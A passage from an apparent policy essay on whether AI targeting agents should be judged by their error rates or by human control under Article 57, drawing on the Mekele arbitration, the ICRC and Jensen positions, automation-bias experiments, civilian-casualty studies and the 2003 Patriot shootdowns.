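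The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, a panel of arbitrators headed by Hans van Houtte, decided a real case of this kind in its *Partial Award* (2004). On June 5, 1998, Eritrea sent four aircraft, one at a time, to attack the airport and its defenses at Mekele, in northern Ethiopia. The first strafed the airport, and the second dropped cluster bombs on or near the runway. The third dropped cluster bombs on the neighborhood around the Ayder School, about seven kilometers from the airport. The commission found that the fourth hit the same neighborhood an hour later. Ethiopia said 53 civilians were killed, including 12 schoolchildren, and 185 were wounded.

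Ethiopia argued that two such errors in a row could not be an accident. The commission acknowledged that this was unlikely but was not convinced that Eritrea had deliberately targeted civilians, since Eritrea had compelling reasons to use its few aircraft against Ethiopia's air force. The inexperienced crews might have loaded the same wrong data into both aiming computers, or the fourth pilot might have aimed at the smoke from the third pilot's bombs.

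The commission still held Eritrea liable for the deaths, injuries and damage, because Eritrea had not taken all feasible precautions. It did not fault the choice of target or weapon, and it accepted that Eritrea had to use some novices because it had very few experienced personnel. But two of the three bombing runs had come nowhere near their intended targets, which the commission took as clear evidence of a lack of essential care. After the bombing, the Eritrean air force questioned only one of the two pilots, inspected neither aircraft's computer and offered no evidence of changes to its training. Eritrea also refused to identify the pilots, and the commission drew adverse inferences from the missing evidence.

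The commission thus held Eritrea liable for failing to take precautions, although it never established why the bombs had hit the neighborhood. It inferred carelessness largely from the result and from Eritrea's conduct afterwards. Outcomes can therefore be important evidence even when the duty concerns conduct. A miss of several kilometers needs an explanation, even though three bombing runs would be far too few to establish an error rate.

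A state that relies on an agent could face the same difficulty. If the agent marked a school as a barracks and the state had kept no record of the data it used, a tribunal might well infer that the state had been careless. The inference would be weaker if the state disclosed full records but the model's reasoning remained obscure. Even then, the tribunal could ask whether it was reasonable to rely on a system whose mistakes nobody could explain.

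### Whether these duties require human judgment

The ICRC and Jensen agree that autonomous weapons must comply with the law of war. They disagree about who has to apply it.

The ICRC starts from the wording of Article 57, which places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". It argues that people have to carry out the obligations of states and armed groups, because these are abstract entities. People can use machines for technical tasks, but they must determine for themselves whether an attack is lawful and remain accountable for that decision.

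The organization also argues that the necessary judgments depend on context that can't be expressed in numbers. A civilian who steals weapons from a base for personal gain keeps the law's protection, while one who steals them to help the enemy loses it for as long as they are participating in the hostilities. The two thefts may look the same on camera. Likewise, a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender can move much like one about to aim it.

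These examples are less decisive than the wording. The ICRC has in mind weapons that compare sensor readings with a preset profile, whereas an agent built on a language model can also use written reports and earlier behavior. Such an agent might judge the theft better than a weapon with a fixed profile could, and perhaps better than a tired officer. Tests could show whether it does, but they could not refute the claim that Article 57 assigns the judgment to people.

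Even so, the ICRC does not claim that existing law requires a person to approve every target. It treats each engagement by an autonomous weapon as an attack that begins when someone activates the weapon, so the legal judgment must come before activation. The commander has to ensure that every strike the weapon might make, throughout its area and period of operation, will be lawful. That is realistic only with strict limits on the targets, place and time. A ship's defensive gun on the open sea could meet this test, but it would be hard to meet with an agent that hunts for trucks around a town.

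The ICRC asks commanders to account for changes that are relevant and reasonably foreseeable, so its position is closer to a very demanding obligation of conduct than to a guarantee of a result. Taken literally, the demand that every possible strike be lawful would rule out an error rate of even 2 in 100, and no human team could meet it either.

Many military agents only support human decisions, and the ICRC's 2026 paper does not cover such tools. However, Jensen quotes the ICRC's 2019 position that the design and use of these tools must enable combatants to make the legal judgments themselves. Giving an officer ten seconds to approve an agent's proposal would be hard to reconcile with that position.

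Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University, replies that Article 57 requires an analysis but doesn't require a human to perform it. He thinks an autonomous system may one day do this as well as people or better. The phrase "plan or decide" covers people at every level of command, including those who send an autonomous weapon into battle, so humans still bear the duties. He cites the US Defense Department's general counsel, Paul Ney, who said in 2019 that human control "is not, and should not be, an end in itself".

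Jensen also uses an example from the researcher Merel Ekelhof, in which an F-16 pilot flies to a target hidden by bad weather. The pilot relies on the briefing, the aircraft's computer and the weapon's guidance system, and does not analyze the target legally. Such attacks are routine, which suggests that the law does not require judgment from the person who releases the bomb.

But the example does not fully support Jensen's argument, because a targeting cell that included a lawyer had reviewed that particular target before the flight. Several people had shared the judgment, whereas no person would make it if an agent chose its own target. The ICRC's argument from the wording is also incomplete, because people can bear a duty without personally performing every step. An engineer who is responsible for a bridge, for example, can rely on software to calculate the loads. The unresolved question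 is whether planners may rely on a proven system to assess each target, or must assess the circumstances of each attack themselves.

State practice does not resolve the question. Jensen reports that Greece and Germany supported a legal requirement for some human control, while other states disagreed. He concludes that no such requirement exists. Since then, 70 states have jointly stressed that people need to exert "appropriate control, judgment and involvement" over the use of weapons. Their statement strengthens the ICRC's case but falls well short of general agreement on what the law requires.

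The ICRC acknowledges that states hold different views on the limits in existing law, and it wants a new treaty. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026), the ICRC supported the UN draft's provisions on human judgment and asked for additions that go beyond existing law where necessary. One would ban autonomous weapons that people can trigger by their presence. Another would limit the targets of the remaining autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars.

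### Whether testing can be the precaution

A commander can take precautions long before an attack, and choosing a reliable weapon is one of them. In *Autonomous weapons systems*, Corn (2016) compares an autonomous weapon with a soldier. Commanders can't be certain that a soldier will obey the law in combat, but they may use soldiers because training and responsible command provide enough confidence that they will. Corn would let militaries field an autonomous weapon only after validating that it provides similar or greater confidence.

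That confidence depends on the setting as well as the machine. Corn points out that neither the Phalanx gun nor a landmine can tell a civilian from an enemy. But almost anything that approaches a warship fast and low, as a missile does, is an attack, whereas anyone can step on a mine. Limiting a weapon to a suitable place can therefore replace some of the judgment it would otherwise require.

The comparison with soldiers is weaker on responsibility. Soldiers have their own legal duties and can refuse an unlawful order, while an agent has no such duties. Testing can establish how often an agent selects lawful targets, but it can't make the agent a person bound by Article 57.

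### Whether a commander must use the more accurate system

Suppose a commander can choose among the arrangements in the reference case. The agent alone makes wrongful strikes in 2 of every 100 attacks, the agent with a human reviewer in 3, and the best human team in 4. The commander knows these results and has good reason to trust them.

Article 57 gives the commander a strong reason to use the agent in some form. It requires commanders to do everything feasible to verify targets. If an available tool halves the error rate, a commander who left it switched off out of habit would probably have failed to take a feasible precaution. Jensen similarly argues that machines that can watch for longer and process more information may help commanders fulfill their duty to choose the least dangerous of several similar targets.

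The obligation covers only what a force has and can practicably use, so it does not require every army to buy the best agent on the market. The Mekele award supports this, since the commission accepted that Eritrea had to use inexperienced crews. A commander also can't decide every case by average performance. If a hospital has just reported that its ambulances are on the road and the agent can't receive that information, the human team may be the safer choice for that attack. Because the duty is to take all feasible precautions, the commander should combine the agent with human checks wherever doing so reduces harm.

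In this example, the reviewer adds one wrongful strike per 100 attacks, and a step that increases expected harm is hard to describe as a precaution. The ICRC argues that a technical feature does not by itself fulfill the duty to take precautions, and that commanders may have to reject an autonomous weapon that is too fast for anyone to intervene and choose another if that would make it possible to minimize civilian harm. But this argument depends on which option causes less harm, so it supports human intervention only when intervention reduces harm. On these figures, it favors using the agent alone.

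The ICRC's separate claim that people must determine whether an attack is lawful does not depend on error rates. If the ICRC is correct, the commander may use the agent without a reviewer only after making the legal assessment, which must cover an area small enough and a period short enough for the commander to foresee what the agent might strike. If Jensen is correct, the agent may make the assessment itself, and the duty to take feasible precautions could sometimes require the commander to let it.

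## The argument that fewer errors should decide

The moral case for the outcome standard does not depend on how lawyers read Article 57. It runs in four steps:

- The rules on targeting exist to prevent wrongful deaths.
- Humans at war cause many wrongful deaths.
- Some systems can cause fewer.
- So it is wrong to require a human where doing so adds deaths.

Suppose again that adding a human reviewer raises the agent's wrongful strikes in the reference case from 2 to 3 in every 100 attacks. A rule meant to protect civilians would then cause some of their deaths. People who want a human involved regardless of results have to explain why that is acceptable.

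Supporters of this argument can start with the purpose of the rules. The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a working paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, describes protecting civilians from unnecessary suffering as "one of the main purposes" of the law of war. Few would dispute that, but the argument needs the stronger claim that no other purpose could justify an additional death. Anyone who values dignity or accountability for its own sake rejects that claim, and lower error rates can't settle the disagreement.

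The argument also shifts from comparing an agent with a human team to comparing an agent alone with an agent under human review. An agent that makes fewer errors than a human team may still do better with a human reviewer than without one. The conclusion therefore depends on how well people check machines, which is a separate question from how well they pick targets.

### Why a machine might make fewer errors

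The roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), argued that robots could eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target. It feels no fear or anger. Engineers can give it better sensors than human eyes and ears, and it can combine more information than a soldier can in the time available. In a mixed unit, it could also report soldiers who break the law.

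Arkin adds that people under stress tend to fit new information to what they already expect. His example is the American warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. Rebecca Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, draws a different lesson from the disaster. In her account, the ship's combat system introduced the error by marking the airliner with the icon of a fighter jet, and the crew trusted the icon despite contradictory data.

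Some of Arkin's reasons apply less well to an agent that only gives advice, because the soldiers who rely on it are still in danger even though the agent is not. If the agent waits for more certainty before it flags a rocket launcher, the launcher may fire on them, so a worried commander may well set the agent to flag more targets.

In a later paper, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin expected machines to outperform humans in narrow situations, "but not soon and not easily", and supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards. He thought there might be a moral imperative to use machines if they came to obey the law better than humans.

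The US working paper relies more on existing weapons. It lists five ways in which autonomy can reduce civilian harm: munitions that disarm or destroy themselves, better awareness of nearby civilians, better forecasts of a weapon's effects, automated targeting, and defenses that give soldiers more time before they fire back. One example is the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, which survived hundreds of American sorties over seven years until a few laser-guided bombs destroyed it. The paper urges states to encourage such innovation rather than ban it.

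But it gives no error rates, and many of its examples concern hitting a target that someone has already chosen. Accuracy doesn't help if that choice is wrong, as it was in 1999, when an American plane dropped a satellite-guided bomb on coordinates that the CIA had supplied for a Yugoslav warehouse. The building at those coordinates was the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and three journalists died.

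### Judging results instead of control

Larry Lewis, who has long studied civilian casualties in US operations, wants the UN talks to focus on preventing mistaken attacks. In a report for the research organization CNA (2018), he warns that following rules is not enough to avoid harm. A study of early self-driving cars found them five times as likely to crash as ordinary cars, although they were never at fault. They obeyed the rules of the road but did not anticipate human drivers who broke them. By the same reasoning, a weapon could comply with the law of war and still kill civilians whom a more careful design would have spared.

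Lewis still considers human judgment essential, but thinks it often does more good before the moment of firing, when staff study normal life in an area or decide where to place their forces. The NATO-led force in Afghanistan made changes of this kind from 2009, and the civilian casualties it caused fell with no apparent harm to its missions. Lewis treats human control as a way to reduce mistakes, and he asks states to compare how often autonomous and other weapons attack the wrong people.

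In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former Navy fighter pilot, proposes replacing demands for "meaningful human control" with two layers of certification. A senior official would certify that a target is legitimate and set the conditions for attacking it. The manufacturer and the military would also have to prove, through rigorous testing, that the weapon identifies and engages such targets better than humans would in similar circumstances. Cummings would also end the US policy that protects manufacturers from liability for battlefield accidents.

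A Tomahawk cruise missile already passes Cummings's test when its target is a well-mapped building. Weapons that had to recognize moving or unexpected targets failed it in 2019, because computer vision was unreliable in unfamiliar scenes. Today's agents are newer than that assessment and need to be tested separately. Cummings's proposal also requires a person to decide in advance what the weapon may attack, so an agent free to strike anything it judged lawful would not qualify, however few errors it made.

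None of these works reports a trial in which an autonomous system made fewer wrongful targeting errors than a human team. They give reasons to expect that result and a method for recognizing it.

### How often people get it wrong

Arkin's main evidence about soldiers comes from the fourth Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT IV), which the US Army's surgeon general set up. According to the Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008), the team assessed the mental health and care of American troops in Iraq from August 28 to October 3, 2006. It surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines anonymously and, for the first time in this series of surveys, asked about battlefield ethics.

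About 10 percent of the troops admitted mistreating noncombatants by hitting or kicking them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Arkin reports that only 47 percent of the soldiers and 38 percent of the marines believed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect, and that 17 percent of the troops wanted to treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with low levels, which supports Arkin's point about emotion.

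These figures are disturbing, but they measure attitudes and mistreatment, not how often a crew strikes the wrong truck. HuffPost also reported that officials chose the units with the most combat exposure, so the results may not hold for the whole force.

Studies of civilian casualties bear more directly on targeting. Lewis reports that misidentification led to about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan. In Kunar province in 2011, soldiers who expected an attack mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. They killed one girl and wounded four others. In Uruzgan province in 2010, a drone crew watched a group of vehicles for three and a half hours. Analysts told the crew that children were present, but this information never reached the ground troops deciding whether to attack. Helicopters then fired on the vehicles, causing 23 civilian casualties.

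In *“Mistakes” in War*, Hathaway and Khan (2024) examined the US military's confidential assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties. They conclude that mistakes are far more common than most people acknowledge, and that some happen predictably because the military learns too little from earlier ones. Two of their cases show how varied the causes can be.

In October 2015, an American gunship attacked a hospital run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 staff and patients. The military disciplined 16 service members. According to Small Wars Journal, its investigation found "avoidable human error", and fatigue, inadequate planning and equipment failure contributed.

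On August 29, 2021, a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including an aid worker and seven children in his family. The military had mistaken the aid worker for an Islamic State fighter, and the children were outside the frame of the drone's video, according to RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022). Crootof attributes the Kunduz and Kabul strikes partly to confirmation bias, the habit of reading ambiguous evidence as support for what one already believes.

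An agent might have prevented some of these errors. It does not tire, and in Uruzgan it could have passed the analysts' warning straight to the ground force. But it could not have seen the children in Kabul without another camera or report. It would also repeat any mistake in its data, such as the one that reportedly led to the strike on the Iranian girls' school.

The evidence leaves little doubt that humans at war cause many wrongful deaths, but it is much weaker on how often they do so per attack. Misidentification could cause half of all civilian casualties whether crews erred in 1 attack in 100 or 1 in 10, so comparing crews with an agent also requires knowing the number of attacks.

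Even the count of casualties is uncertain. The US military put the civilian death toll from its coalition's airstrikes against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria at 1,417, but The New York Times concluded, after visiting more than 100 strike sites, that the true number was far higher. Undercounting makes human crews look better than they are. When an agent is tested in a trial where the organizers know every correct answer, all its errors are counted, so comparing its test results directly with the crews' official record could be unfair to the agent.

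### Which humans to compare it with

The reference case compares the agent with the best human team, but an advocate could compare it with a weaker one. Suppose that average crews make wrongful strikes in 8 of every 100 attacks, the best crew in 4 and an agent in 5. The agent does better than average crews but worse than the best one. Suppose also that average crews would make only 4 wrongful strikes per 100 attacks if they had the agent's sensors and ten more minutes per target. The force could then save more civilians by giving its crews those sensors and the extra time than by replacing them with the agent.

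The average crew is the right baseline if the agent will replace ordinary crews and nothing else can change. The best crew is usually too demanding a baseline because no force can send its best people on every mission, but it is fair for missions those people would otherwise fly. Comparing the agent with a crew that has the same sensors and time shows whether the agent's judgment is better or only its equipment. But that comparison is artificial when a missile is seconds away and no human could have more time. For an actual decision, the fairest baseline is the best arrangement the force could provide in practice for that mission.

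According to *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* (Marguiles, 2025), the Air Force's inspector general found that a lack of high-resolution video contributed to the Kabul strike. An agent with better video might have done better than that crew, but the crew might also have improved with the same equipment.

Good equipment isn't sufficient either. Lewis found that drones in Afghanistan had civilian casualty incidents at ten times the rate of manned aircraft, despite their high-resolution cameras and small weapons. The data covered mid-2010 to mid-2011 (Common Dreams, 2013). Lewis blames the complex chain of command and poor sharing of information, among other things. The finding is a reason not to predict a whole system's performance from the quality of its parts, but it is not evidence against autonomy, because humans controlled these drones.

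Human performance can also improve. Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, studied a US brigade of about 3,500 soldiers in Iraq whose leaders gave them a 60-to-90-minute training session built around film clips and discussion. Before the training, 13.6 percent of 397 soldiers surveyed reported damaging private property unnecessarily. About three months afterwards, 5.0 percent of 421 did. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36.0 to 58.9 percent. The study had no untrained comparison group, so other changes during the deployment may explain part of the difference, and it did not measure targeting errors. Still, a regulator who fixed the human baseline in 2006 would have set the standard for agents too low.

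Orders also affect the human baseline. *US Slams New Study on Afghan Civilian Casualties* (Gul, 2020) reports that the Costs of War project at Brown University linked a 330 percent rise in Afghan civilian deaths from airstrikes to looser US rules of engagement in 2017. The US military called the analysis one-sided and its data disputed. If the project is right, much of what looks like human error reflects the risks commanders choose to accept, and they could give an agent equally loose rules.

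### Easy missions and hard ones

Lewis recommends introducing autonomous weapons first where civilians are rare or easy to recognize, such as under water or in air defense. This is sensible, but the early record will then come mostly from easy missions. In the following invented example, the agent makes twice as many errors as human crews on each kind of mission and still has the better overall record.

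| Missions | Agent's wrongful strikes | Human crews' wrongful strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated military sites | 18 of 900 (2%) | 1 of 100 (1%) |
| Targets in towns | 20 of 100 (20%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |
| All missions | 38 of 1,000 (3.8%) | 91 of 1,000 (9.1%) |

The agent looks better only because it received the easier missions. A commander who relied on the overall figures and sent it into the towns would double the number of wrongful strikes there. A fair test therefore compares the agent and the crews on the same missions, in the proportions that the agent will face. The test has to be repeated when those proportions change, and commanders will be tempted to change them if the agent does well.

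### A lower rate and more strikes

Even a fair comparison of error rates leaves out the number of strikes. Suppose human crews carry out 100 strikes a month and 10 percent, or 10 strikes, are wrongful. An agent halves the error rate to 5 percent but lets the force carry out 1,000 strikes a month. Now 50 strikes a month are wrongful, five times as many as before. Halving the error rate reduces the number of wrongful strikes only if the total number of strikes less than doubles.

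Language models have reportedly multiplied Maven's capacity, so this is a realistic concern. An outcome standard can address it by limiting the total number of wrongful strikes as well as the rate. With a limit of 10 wrongful strikes a month, a force using this agent could expect to carry out 200 strikes, twice as many as before. But a strict limit could stop an army from defending a town under heavy attack, so it would have to depend on what the strikes were for.

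Supporters of faster targeting can reply that more strikes may end a war sooner. A ten-month war at the slower pace involves 100 wrongful strikes. At the faster pace, the force reaches 100 in two months, so the war would have to end before then to reduce the total.

The reply is stronger once other deaths are included. Suppose each wrongful strike kills one civilian, while enemy fire, hunger and disease kill another 60 every month. In the slower war, 70 civilians die each month, or 700 over ten months. In the faster one, 110 die each month, so fewer die in total if it ends within six months. A faster campaign is therefore easier to justify when more civilians are dying from other causes of the war.

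This reply needs evidence that the additional strikes would shorten the war by that much. Commanders usually attack the most valuable targets first, so the last 900 strikes may achieve far less than the first 100. Researchers would have to compare similar campaigns with different rates of attack and separate the effect of the strikes from that of troop numbers, foreign aid and negotiations. They would also have to count the fighters the enemy recruited in response to the strikes.

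Evidence from Afghanistan suggests the opposite. *Civilian deaths undermining US military missions* reports on an Open Society Foundations study whose co-author Christopher Kolenda, an Army veteran, concluded that civilian harm "accelerated the insurgency". Informed Comment (2010), a historian's blog, drew a similar conclusion from a National Bureau of Economic Research study, and argued that General Stanley McChrystal's tighter limits on airstrikes had probably reduced the number of attacks. However, insurgents depend on local recruits and support, so a war between regular armies could turn out differently.

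## Whether a human in the process reduces errors

Many people defend human involvement because a person can catch a machine's mistakes. This is an empirical claim, and whether it is true can depend on the reviewer. The "humans for now" position depends entirely on this claim. In the reference case, the agent's rate of 3 wrongful strikes in 100 with a reviewer is only an assumption.

Suppose an officer must approve or reject an agent's finding that a truck is a rocket launcher. To be of any use, the officer needs four things:

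- Independent information: the officer can look at something other than the agent's conclusion, such as the original video.
- Time: the officer has long enough to study it.
- Competence: the officer can tell a launcher from a drilling rig and knows where the agent tends to fail.
- Authority to refuse: the officer can say no without suffering for having slowed the operation.

Someone who lacks one of these can't make up for it with the others. An expert who has ten free minutes but no video can only judge whether the agent's conclusion sounds plausible, and wrong conclusions often sound plausible.

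### What a reviewer changes

Suppose an agent recommends 1,000 targets and 50 of them are wrong. If the force strikes them all, 5 percent of its strikes are wrongful. Now suppose a careful reviewer stops 30 percent of the wrong recommendations and mistakenly stops 10 percent of the right ones. The force then strikes 35 wrong targets and 855 right ones, so the error rate falls to 3.9 percent. It avoids 15 wrongful strikes but loses 95 right targets, or about six for each wrongful strike avoided.

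A hurried reviewer stops only 2 percent of the wrong recommendations. The effect on the error rate depends on how many correct ones the reviewer also stops.

| Reviewer | Wrong ones stopped | Right ones stopped | Strikes | Wrongful strikes | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 50 | 5.0% |
| Careful | 15 (30%) | 95 (10%) | 890 | 35 | 3.9% |
| Hurried, approves nearly everything | 1 (2%) | 19 (2%) | 980 | 49 | 5.0% |
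| Hurried, refuses more of the right ones | 1 (2%) | 95 (10%) | 904 | 49 | 5.4% |

Review lowers the error rate only if the reviewer stops a larger share of the wrong recommendations than of the right ones. A reviewer who rejected targets by tossing a coin would halve the number of strikes without changing the error rate. The last reviewer in the table prevents one wrongful strike, but if the force replaced every rejected target with a new one until it had made 1,000 strikes, about 54 of them would be wrongful, more than with no reviewer.

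All these reviewers can only veto the agent's recommendations, which makes it hard for them to raise the error rate much. To raise the reference agent's rate from 2 to 3 percent, a reviewer would have to reject a third of the good targets and none of the bad ones. An officer who can also order attacks that the agent advised against can raise it with far fewer bad decisions. For example, if the officer approves 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them wrong, and adds 100 targets, 13 of them wrong, the rate reaches 3 percent. A rule that requires a human should therefore specify whether that person may add targets or only remove them.

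### Human-AI teams in experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. It expressed differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary, to compare results from different tasks. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. On average, the combinations scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two did better alone.

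The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI did, the combination was worse than the AI alone by 0.54. One team found both patterns with the same experimental design. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent and the two together 69 percent. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73 percent of the time, but people were right 81 percent and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine.

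These findings come mostly from older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect 420 papers on generative AI, which includes language models. They found the same pattern. People working with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.35, although only 171 of the 1,955 measurements allowed the second comparison.

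In the reference case, the agent is better than the best human team, the condition under which human involvement did harm in these experiments. But the findings don't carry over directly to a reviewer with a veto. In more than 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the person made the final choice and could overrule the AI in either direction. Many experiments also score overall accuracy, which treats a missed target and a wrongful strike as equally bad. By that measure, the careful reviewer in the table makes results worse, lowering correct decisions from 950 to 870 in 1,000, but the reviewer also lowers the share of strikes that are wrongful. Whether the reviewer is worth having depends on whether avoiding one wrongful strike justifies passing up six good targets, some of which the force could attack later after a second look.

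The researchers still want people and AI to work together, but in better ways, especially by giving each the parts of a task it does best. Only three of the 106 experiments fixed such a division in advance, too few to show a reliable gain, but the 2026 analysis linked divided work with better results. In targeting, an agent might track vehicles while an officer identifies each one without first seeing the agent's identification.

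### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

A reviewer can have both automation bias and its opposite, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to tell a friendly aircraft from an enemy one by the shape of its wings and tail, which were partly hidden in the image. In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation from a supposed AI or human analyst, right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those in the middle and 16 percent for those with the most. Trust in AI seems to rise with a little knowledge of it and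 fall with more. Switching was not always a mistake, since some of the advice was right.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of all trials, including those where the advice was good, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. Using a model, the researchers estimated that when the advice was wrong, cadets had an 8.3 percent chance of following it and the public had an 18.2 percent chance.

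The cadets rejected correct recommendations about as often as the public did, in 44.4 percent of trials compared with 45.1 percent. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when they believed the adviser had been extensively tested. Giving weight to testing is sensible, but it means that an inaccurate test report could mislead even a careful officer.

The study is encouraging about military education, but it can't isolate the effect of that education because the public took the test three years earlier. Cadets who volunteer for a survey may also behave differently from tired officers under fire. Rejecting good advice can be deadly too. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite the Vincennes, whose combat system, in their account, correctly identified the Iranian airliner before the crew overrode it. Crootof gives nearly the opposite account, in which the crew trusted a misleading icon, but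 in both versions the people in the process failed to prevent the disaster.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed 135 people a rapid series of images marked as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to recall which it was and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot gave advice that, unknown to participants, was random. When it disagreed with them, they reversed their identification 58.3 percent of the time. Their accuracy was 72.1 percent before its advice and 53.8 percent after it disagreed. These participants had almost nothing to check the advice against, while those in the aircraft studies could compare a wing or tail with a guide, which may explain part of the difference in results.

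Professional expertise only partly protects against wrong AI suggestions. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among the most experienced radiologists and from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among the least experienced.

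Training in AI did not solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output. Those who received ChatGPT's unaltered advice scored 84.9 percent on diagnostic reasoning. Those whose advice contained planted errors in three of six cases scored 73.3 percent, although they were free to ignore the advice.

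Doctors can also underuse a good model. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors with a language model scored 76 percent and doctors without one scored 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

### Checking an agent's work

A person reviewing an agent's work sees the result of a long series of steps. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 people who supervised a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's program had a defect that the automatic checks missed, and the instructions warned that those checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 of these defects. In 79 percent of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A commander therefore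 could not have relied on these reviewers to say which of their approvals were doubtful.

Beginners resolved 17 percent of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57 percent, while experience with agent tools made no measurable difference. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time probably went into the repair, so these figures don't prove that participants would have resolved the other defects with five more minutes.

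Participants' vigilance also faded quickly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The samples are small, but the result suggests that human checking may become less effective as agents improve. In the reference case, the agent is right 98 times in 100, so its reviewer would see few failures that serve as reminders to stay alert.

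Better displays may not be enough to make human reviewers more accurate. In user studies for *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface that set out the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, and that people must supervise the work as it happens. For a targeting agent, that might mean showing an officer each report as the agent discards it, which would take up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

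AI systems are starting to outperform people in military planning as well. According to the Air Force Test Center's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, people in a US experiment called DASH 3 took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48 percent of these were viable. The best AI systems took less than a minute, and 97 percent of their courses of action were viable. This compares the best machines with typical people, and checking a plan may be easier than writing one. Still, in the pooled experiments, human involvement made results worse when the AI outperformed people, as it did here. After an earlier round, a general told Breaking Defense (2025) that a human would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future. According to the article, subtle errors take more expertise to correct.

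### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is a US Army system that detects and shoots down missiles and aircraft. In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado jet and an American fighter, killing three aircrew. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that a Patriot system also mistakenly tracked another American fighter, whose pilot bombed a radar in response.

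The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when the system misidentified it as an Iraqi anti-radar missile. The equipment that should have identified it as friendly had failed. According to a British government report quoted by The Register (2004), the system's American crew was inexperienced, relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that could have helped it recognize the aircraft independently.

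According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the sky had "atrophied".

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of Pentagon advisers, concluded that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that their operators should have played a greater part in choosing targets, SpaceNews reported. The panel still called the system a substantial success because it had apparently intercepted nine Iraqi missiles. On those figures, 2 of the 11 objects that Patriots brought down (18 percent) were friendly. The error rate would look far smaller if measured against all the friendly aircraft that flew past safely.

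Giving the same Patriot crews a greater role might have helped little, because the Army had not prepared them to disagree with the system. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the Patriot with Aegis, the Navy's air-defense system. It finds that the Army's training and procedures favored trusting the system, while the Navy's favored relying on the human. The Navy's approach does not guarantee against errors, since the Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, was an Aegis ship.

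### When a human role excuses a bad system

The policy scholar Ben Green goes further and argues that requiring a human can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he finds that the great majority of the evidence shows people failing to provide the oversight that such policies expect. The policies create a false sense of security, which makes it easier to adopt a flawed system. They also reduce the accountability of the vendors and officials behind the system, and the human reviewer may become a scapegoat.

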